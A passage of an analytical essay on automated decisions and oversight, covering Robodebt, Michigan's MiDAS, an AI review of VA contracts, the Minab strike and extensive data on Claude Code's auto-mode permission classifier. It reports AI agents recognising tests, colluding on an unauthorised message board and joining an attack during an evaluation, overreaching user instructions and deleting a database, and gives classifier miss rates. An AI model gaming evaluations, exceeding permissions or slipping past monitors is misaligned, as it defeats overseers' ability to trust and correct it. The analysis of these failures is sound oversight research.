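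Counting the successful repairs, which public reports leave out, could change the verdict on automation. Suppose automation repairs 20,000 faults a year, each of which would otherwise have stopped one service for half an hour. That saves 10,000 hours of service. If one repair goes badly wrong and stops 1,000 services for 14 hours, that loses 14,000 hours. The automation does more harm than good if this happens once a year, but not if it happens once every two years. The public reports would look much the same in both cases.

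Companies that sell AI agents have the opposite bias. AWS says customers who tried its incident agent reported up to 75% shorter repair times, but that figure is the best result and does not show how often the agent made matters worse. A fair assessment would count every repair an agent attempted and the damage from those that failed.

Tane suggests a trial in which an agent investigates a company's noisiest alert for two weeks while engineers count how often they find something it missed. This is a sensible way to test routine work and takes little effort. But if a company has one severe incident a year, a two-week trial has only about a 4% chance of including it. Engineers could instead recreate past outages in a copy of the system and let the agent try to repair them. Ideally they would change the details, since the model's training data may include public accounts such as AWS's report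 on its October 2025 outage.

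## Bad records and wrong rules applied faster

When an AWS program applied an outdated plan, databases stopped responding and engineers soon knew something was wrong. Software that decides people's cases can rely on equally bad information without visibly failing. It keeps issuing decisions, and a wrong one looks much like a right one to everyone except the person it affects. Australia ran such a system for more than four years, and the US state of Michigan for almost two. AI models have since started doing similar work, including reviewing contracts and helping choose targets for air strikes.

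### Five properties of good data

An overseer's data should have five separate properties. Data with four of them can still lead to wrong decisions for lack of the fifth.

| Property | Meaning | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The data matched the facts when somebody recorded them | An AI tool valued contracts at $34 million when some were worth as little as $35,000 |
| Current | The facts have not changed since | US records reportedly still listed an Iranian school as a military site |
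| Complete | The data include everything the decision depends on | Michigan's software accused people of fraud without all the information it needed |
| Representative | The data, and the assumptions behind the rule, suit the cases now under judgement | Australia assumed that people with irregular work earned the same amount every fortnight |
| Not alterable by the party being judged | That party can neither change the evidence nor tailor its behaviour to the check | An AI model behaves better when it recognises a test |

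Speed mainly helps keep data current. Software that rereads its sources every minute has newer data than a clerk who checks them once a year. But rereading a wrong entry does not correct it, and software that decides within seconds may act before a late document arrives.

### Robodebt

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, explains that under Robodebt the Department of Human Services looked for overpaid welfare benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging". This method spread a person's annual income evenly across fortnights, although the benefit depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

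Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$300. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to A$350 less in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, so the software issues a demand for A$4,550, although she owes nothing. The annual figure is correct, so nobody would find the error by checking it.

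Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that averaging suited people with stable earnings all year, which many welfare recipients don't have. Students were especially likely to get a wrong result because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone for almost three more years. In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied even partly on averaging to zero, according to the summary *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. People who had already paid these debts had therefore paid money they did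 not owe.

The royal commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The Goulburn Post reported that the commission recommended referring several people for criminal or civil action but did not name them publicly.

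A clerk with a calculator would also have arrived at A$4,550, so the flaw was in the rule. Automation let the department apply that rule to hundreds of thousands of people without looking into how each of them had worked. An officer who asked the woman for her payslips could have cleared her quickly, if the department let payslips override the average. If each check had taken four hours, 400,000 cases would have occupied about 200 officers for the life of the scheme, which is a small number given that it claimed A$1.73 billion.

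Slow human review did catch the flaw. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard challenges to government decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. Each ruling helped one person, and the department kept applying the rule to everybody else. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues. It also recommends that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security. With such an alert system, the department's leaders might have corrected the fault years earlier.

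### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The software looked for fraud in benefit claims, and until August 2015 it also decided many cases and set the penalties by itself.

When the state first re-examined 22,427 fraud findings, it found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). News reports often repeat that figure, but it covers only part of the cases. The final results are in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reviewed all 62,784 findings that people had not appealed:

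| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The precision of the software's own findings was therefore about 15%. The 85% is the share of those findings that were wrong, not a false positive rate, which would also count the honest claimants whom the software never accused. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. The software was thus often right about the overpayment but wrong about the fraud, which depends on intent, and it could not establish intent by comparing wage records.

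Investigators who follow a wrong rule can repeat its errors however quickly or slowly they work. An earlier notice from the agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), makes it possible to separate the effect of the flawed rule from that of haste. It covers the first 14,454 reviews of cases that staff had also handled, of which the agency reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked while claiming benefits. This was essentially Robodebt's mistake, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Excluding those cases, the agency reversed about 1,900 of the remaining 9,500 findings, which lowers the reversal rate from 47.5% to 20%.

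Haste probably explains some of the other reversed decisions. In 15% of the reversals the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the decision. A phone call or a few weeks' wait might have prevented the accusation in these roughly 1,500 cases, or in fewer, since some of the information may not have existed at the time.

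The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that people caught some of the software's mistakes, though the cases that went to investigators may have been different from the start. Investigators could also do little about data they didn't know were missing. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, which often led it to accuse people based on incomplete information.

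Few of the accused got these mistakes corrected through appeals, which settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they could not appeal in time. When people did appeal, judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of cases, so anyone in the agency who followed the appeals could have seen that something was badly wrong.

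The agency ended computer-only fraud decisions in August 2015, and a 2017 court agreement confirmed the change. The state had to refund more than $20.8 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, considerably more than the system had cost.

### An AI review of veterans' contracts

MiDAS and Robodebt applied fixed rules. A language model can also read documents and interpret vague instructions, which gives it more ways to make mistakes. In February 2025 an executive order gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, Sahil Lavingia had the job of finding contracts to cut. He was a software engineer with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then under Elon Musk, and had no experience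 in health care or government.

Lavingia finished the first version of an AI tool on his second day. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and found that the tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. In a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica found problems with the data and the rule.

The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, and sometimes an outdated version of the contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of about $37 billion. More than a thousand identical values should have raised suspicion, and the correct values were available in public databases.

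The rule was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but it did not properly define which other services were essential. The model therefore flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several steps removed from treatment. It also flagged a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model had recorded every field for that contract as "not found" and flagged it on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support, whereas a careful reviewer would have treated the empty record as a reason to open the file.

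Lavingia and his colleagues corrected some of the tool's mistakes, but ProPublica found that every correction in the instructions dealt with contracts the model had wrongly failed to flag. Correcting only those mistakes can lower the false negative rate while the false positive rate rises unnoticed.

Lavingia acknowledged the flaws and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. He maintained that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it, and that VA staff corrected the wrong values. The VA also says that its experts and senior staff review each decision several times. If so, the tool only did triage, and the harm depends on how many of its mistakes the reviewers missed. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, though this does not establish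 that the tool caused the cancellations.

Outsiders cannot easily find out which contracts the VA cancelled. Democrats on a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had disclosed, and said the VA's lists contained significant errors, ProPublica later reported. Some VA employees also said human review was rushed. Before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters.

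The VA had enough staff to review its roughly 76,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, although Lavingia said that nobody could have, and one person could not. At half an hour per contract, the work would have taken about 216 people a month. The VA employed nearly 500,000 people, and its nurses could have explained what medical equipment such as a ceiling lift was for.

### The strike on a school in Minab

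On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from press reports citing unnamed officials.

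The school building was once part of a naval base but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) found satellite images showing that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field had appeared and the walls were blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still passed the building to Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, labeled as a military target. According to The Decoder, an intelligence analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military database.

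Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders select targets. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's model Claude. American forces and their allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final call, but AI's exact role remains unresolved.

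Press reports describe two different ways in which warnings failed. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) cites sources who say that senior commanders, rushing to supply targets, bypassed database warnings about severely outdated intelligence for "expediency". In September the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) summarised American reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

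Both accounts may be true, since different people may have made the two mistakes, but each mistake calls for a different remedy. If commanders ignored warnings, software could hold back a target until someone has confirmed the intelligence. If staff and the supplier each thought the other was checking for old data, the military needed to assign that job before it used the system. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased review also cites cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

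The wrong label was years older than the war, so a slower campaign could have used it too. In 1988, without any AI, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. But a slower campaign would have left time to check the label against a recent picture. If confirming each of the first 1,000 targets had taken two hours, 50 analysts could have finished in a 40-hour week. Because the United States and Israel chose when to begin, and buildings stay in place, analysts could have done most of this work before the first day.

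Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often resulted from false assumptions that nobody had challenged. He thinks AI can speed up this error if it just copies existing military tasks, and that the greatest risk is failing to check the results afterwards. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the thorough intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official responded that an independent investigation had replaced it. Meanwhile the campaign had continued, striking 13,000 targets in the first month. If one in 1,000 of those targets had a similarly outdated label, that would mean 13 such strikes.

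### When the party being judged can affect the evidence

Central Command also controlled the evidence about its own strike. An officer from outside the command submitted a first report in April, but the command kept it and let only a handful of officers see the interviews. There is no evidence that the command changed anything, but outsiders have less reason to trust findings that the organisation under investigation has held for months.

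A company's automated tests can also mislead if a model recognises them and behaves better in them than it does with real users. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Testers have no grounds to assume that a model showing such signs behaves the same with real users as it does in tests, although the signs do not prove that it is hiding anything.

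More tests can make this problem worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, so it misbehaves in only 0.2% of all tests. With 100 tests, the company will probably see no misbehaviour, and a careful statistician will say that the true rate could be as high as 3%, a range that includes the real rate of 2%. With 100,000 automated tests, the company will see about 200 failures and estimate a rate between 0.17% and 0.23%, which is far more precise but excludes the real rate.

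In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity evaluation, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

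An agent that knows how it is scored can aim for the score instead of the task, and its later results are then weak evidence of how it would do the task elsewhere. Running the same test more often doesn't fix this, so testers need to keep the scoring and the records where agents can't access them, and discard results once they suspect a leak. They can also compare test results with records of real use. A large difference would suggest that the model treats tests differently from real use.

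### How good do the data have to be?

Somebody should measure the errors in an agency's records, the process should limit what an error can do, and someone who can challenge the errors should be able to see them. This is a more reasonable demand than perfect records, because an agency that waited for those would never recover an overpayment or stop a fraud. The people who did this work by hand also used outdated files and rough estimates.

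Measuring an error rate can take little work. If Michigan's agency had re-examined 100 randomly chosen findings by the software after the first month, about 85 would probably have been wrong, and almost certainly more than 70. The software made about 1,800 findings a month on average, so stopping it then would have left about 1,550 wrong findings instead of 34,200.

An error does much less damage when the software can only trigger a request for information. Income averaging would have been defensible as triage if a large discrepancy had led to a request for payslips. It became unlawful when the government used it to establish a debt. The royal commission recommended that staff not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to. This limits the harm before anyone knows whether the average is right.

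People can challenge an error only if they know about it. The commission recommended that government websites explain in plain language how automated decisions work, that people have a clear way to seek review, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules. These measures would have helped the welfare recipients and the Michigan claimants. The people in the school in Minab could not appeal, so someone inside the military needed to be able to object for them before the strike. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note had the right information but no way to block a target.

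An agency that counts only appeals also learns nothing about its false negatives, because people who get away with fraud have no reason to appeal. This matters even more in the oversight of AI agents, where the most serious errors may be the harmful actions that a check allows. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, the check allowed about 9,900, of which one was harmful. A random sample of 100 allowed commands would have only about a 1% chance of including it. To measure misses this rare, testers have to give the check harmful commands they have prepared and count how many it allows.

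## Are AI reviewers worse than the people they replace?

In an Anthropic study published in August 2026, 1,053 human reviewers and Claude Code's permission classifier judged the same prepared harmful commands, and the people missed far more of them. Any claim that automation worsens oversight has to account for this result, because even a fast process that makes mistakes may make fewer than the people it replaces.

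### How the classifier works

Until August, Claude Code normally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its main individual and team plans start in "auto mode", in which software makes these decisions. The agent can read and search files without any check. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can later inspect and reverse those edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.

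The classifier checks everything else, such as web requests and shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), in two passes. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no, and the second is slower and uses the same AI model. If the classifier keeps blocking the agent, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a command. It removes the results because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some useful information. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

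Anthropic designed the classifier to block, among other things, an agent that searches for other credentials after a login error. The agent at PocketOS did much the same before it deleted the database.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic first tested the classifier on three sets of actions: ordinary commands from its own employees' sessions, real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

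| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels most of the filter's false alarms, but it also lets through roughly ten more of every hundred overreaching actions. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would catch about 9 of them and block 850 harmless actions, for a precision of 1%. With both stages, the classifier would catch about 8 and block 40 harmless actions, for a precision of 17%. The extra miss is probably worth accepting, since users who faced 850 needless blocks might well switch the classifier off.

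The 17% is 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. This range doesn't account for dangerous actions that everyone overlooked, which could make the true rate higher. The set contains none of these because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, an action that is related to the request but not authorised by it.

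Anthropic called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. The company did not yet have a figure for how many dangerous actions a typical user catches.

### One dangerous command per tester

The August study supplied that figure. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals are enough to work out every combination of verdicts:

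| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

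The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but differences between testers might too, because those who click through prompts fastest reach the fiftieth soonest. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random.

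Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, by the end of a long session they were hardly better at stopping dangerous commands than someone who refused the same share of prompts at random.

### Would developers do better on their own projects?

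The testers had no projects of their own at risk. A developer may immediately recognise the name of the company's live database, and has a strong reason to read a command that would delete it. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Developers at work could catch well over 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times that share to match the classifier.

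People can also stop an agent between permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* summarises an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent's work as a whole and stepping in, which a test of single prompts doesn't measure. Watching works when an agent goes wrong gradually over several minutes, but it would not have helped with a nine-second deletion.

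Anthropic has also tried to measure harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

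This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they worked on riskier systems. The AI grader may also have made mistakes. The biggest weakness is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

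Anthropic was also testing its own product in an announcement that promoted it. OpenAI, a competitor, reports a similar catch rate for its coding agent, Codex, in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Its AI reviewer blocked 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. That makes Anthropic's 89% more believable, although OpenAI has the same interest in a good result. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

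Outside firms have tested parts of auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack Claude models in auto mode with instructions hidden in outside content, and never succeeded. This is only weak evidence about auto mode itself, because such attacks succeeded just 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models running without permission checks. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI security, wants more independent confirmation before he believes Anthropic has solved this problem.

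### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

A test that Anthropic did not arrange gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. The purpose of each request was clear, but most left some detail unspecified. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but the name of that job differs by only one letter from the name of a job the agent must leave alone.

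The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode stopped 27 of these and let 115 through, a miss rate of 81%. Two features of the test explain most of the difference from Anthropic's 17%.

Auto mode never checked 51 of the 115 missed actions, because they were edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts such edits on the assumption that they change code, which a user can review later. In this test, the folder also held files listing the jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual delete command, it often edited the list instead. These edits had the same effect as a command that the classifier would have examined, though the agent wasn't trying to evade it.

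The classifier also did badly on the actions it did examine. It missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). Ji and colleagues had deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to work out exactly what the user had agreed to. It had to do so without the results of the agent's searches, which might have shown who owned a job. Misjudging what the user had agreed to was also behind most of the classifier's misses in March.

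| Test in 2026 | Unsafe actions | Missed by the classifier | Missed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreach at Anthropic, March | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, April | 142 | 81% | Not measured |
| The same, without unchecked file edits | 91 | 70% | Not measured |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | 1,053 | 11% | 86.4% |

Ji and colleagues say their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, since the two tests used different kinds of work. The miss rate a company should expect depends on what share of its agent's dangerous actions are ambiguous. If a tenth were as ambiguous as those in the April test and the rest were as obvious as those in August, the classifier would miss about 18% of all dangerous actions. If half were ambiguous, it would miss 46%.

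The April test used one AI model and simulated systems, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. More importantly for the comparison with people, no human reviewed the 253 changes. A reviewer who knew the jobs might have noticed the wrong letter, but one on their fiftieth prompt probably would not have.

A better reviewer may not help if the prompt leaves out the decisive fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears temporary files before rebuilding a program. In one project it does only that, but in another a changed settings file makes it delete the source code and its history. The command is identical in both projects, so nobody can tell from reading it what it will delete.

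The researchers built 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way and ran auto mode on them, using an OpenAI model as the classifier instead of Anthropic's. Damage occurred in 62.7% of the tasks. It fell to 6.9% when the same model judged each command after a trial run in a sealed-off copy of the project, with a short report of what had changed. Human reviewers have the same difficulty with prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them, in 31 cases because the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

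### Why people approve almost everything

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop forming an independent view. Approval fatigue comes from repetition and can affect even people who distrust the machine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that people who stop scrutinising what they approve may eventually lose the skills they need to judge it. Unread alarms in hospitals and security teams are a related problem, but a permission prompt is worse in one respect, because work stops until the person answers and approving is the quickest way to resume it.

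People who review code carefully can still be careless about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than others, which suggests that warnings alone won't prevent it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), people who work with software said they stopped reading permission requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information, so their repeated approvals were not always a sign of trust.

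Greater effort does not guarantee better judgement either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is the original account of the experiment mentioned earlier, in which 36 people overlooked silent defects. It adds that they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about as confident on tasks where people found few of the defects as on tasks where people found most of them.

Other errors come from reviewers' loyalties rather than lapses in attention, so rest would not prevent them. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Commission study in which human overseers were right only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals ahead of the principles they were meant to apply.

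The way a system asks for approval matters too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, but only 3% of single permission prompts. Plans are written in ordinary language and come up far less often than permission prompts, and a user who objects to a plan can still change the whole task. However, the two figures don't measure the same skill, because people may reject a safe plan simply to ask for a different feature. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also warns that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although the agent may depart from it.

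*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much better human performance than Anthropic did. In the study, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve or block each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They had only 18 decisions to make, which were described in plain language and involved money and privacy rather than shell commands.

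In another group, an AI model first approved 8 harmless actions and passed the 10 it was unsure of to the participant, including all 7 unrequested ones. The participants then approved 46% of the unrequested actions. If the software had blocked those 10 actions instead, it would have stopped all 7 unrequested ones, but also 3 of the 11 that the user's tasks required. Some of the participants' approvals were probably sensible. More than four in five people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

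Sending fewer cases to people should reduce fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system can be less safe when it refers more actions to a person. If an agent makes 500 requests a day, 5 of them dangerous, a person who reviews them all and catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops about one every four days. If software passes on only 40 requests, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and the person catches 17% of those, they stop about two every three days. That is nearly three times as many, but most of the dangerous requests still get through.

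*Oversight Has a Capacity* also found that people agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some apparent reviewer mistakes may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

### Which people should the classifier have to beat?

A fair comparison is between AI reviewers and the people who would otherwise do the reviewing, with the attention, time and information those people would actually have. For routine commands in long coding sessions, those people are more like the August testers than an ideal reviewer, and the classifier is clearly better. Many would not review anything. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. If people caught 60% of the dangerous commands they were asked to approve, about the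 rate in Yan's experiment, but were never asked in a quarter of sessions, they would catch only 45% overall.

For a rare change to a live system, the alternative to an AI reviewer may be an engineer who knows that system and has an hour to check the command. No study here measured how well such an engineer performs, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes of this kind.

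The comparison should also count the extra work that automation makes possible. Anthropic says auto mode's users at companies submit about 25% more code changes. Suppose dangerous actions rise in proportion, from 100 to 125. At the March miss rate of 17%, the classifier would let through about 21 of them. Human reviewers who catch 13.6% would let through 86 of the original 100, and those who catch 60% would let through 40. Reviewers would have to catch more than 79% to do better than the classifier, so the additional volume matters little unless they are very good.

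The result changes for commands as ambiguous as those in the April test. At a miss rate of 81%, the classifier would let through about 101 of the 125 dangerous actions. Automation would then have made oversight worse, even if the people it replaced had approved all of the original 100. We don't know whether real users would catch many ambiguous commands. Anthropic could find out by repeating its August experiment with developers working on their own projects and including ambiguous commands as well as obvious ones.

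## When many AI checks share the same mistakes

A company that doubts its AI reviewer can add more copies of it, because they cost little and work in parallel. But copies of one model tend to misread the same commands, so if a hundred of them approve a command, most of the extra approvals may add little evidence that it is safe. Mistakes that several reviewers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Because of them, faster checking can make people much more confident when they have learned hardly anything new.

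### What a hundred checks are worth

Suppose *n* reviewers each score how dangerous a command is, and someone averages the scores. If their errors are unrelated, the errors partly cancel out, and the variance of the average (its typical squared error) falls to 1/*n* of a single reviewer's. Now let *r* be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance then falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, so the group is as reliable as a smaller number of reviewers with unrelated errors:

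effective number of independent checks = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people from one household.

| Checks | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | None | 20 | 5 | 2 |

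However many checks a company runs, they count as at most 1/*r* independent checks. With *r* = 0.2, that limit is 5, and 100 checks count as about 4.8. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 costs ten times as much and adds less than a fifth of one independent check. If the company could instead lower *r* to 0.05, its original 100 checks would count as nearly 17.

The formula applies to averages, but shared errors also limit the many systems that block an action if any reviewer objects. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are unrelated, all five will miss only 1 in 100,000 harmful actions. But if half of each reviewer's misses involve a kind of action that all of them overlook, at least 5% of harmful actions will get past all five, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not catch them.

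A useful second reviewer has to catch a reasonable share of the harmful cases as well as make different mistakes from the first. In Anthropic's August experiment with planted commands, the correlation between the human testers' misses and the classifier's works out at only about 0.09, but the testers still added almost nothing because they missed so many commands.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

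Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, began with a measure of how far two models share mistakes. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone, so simple agreement exaggerates their similarity. A standard correction is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

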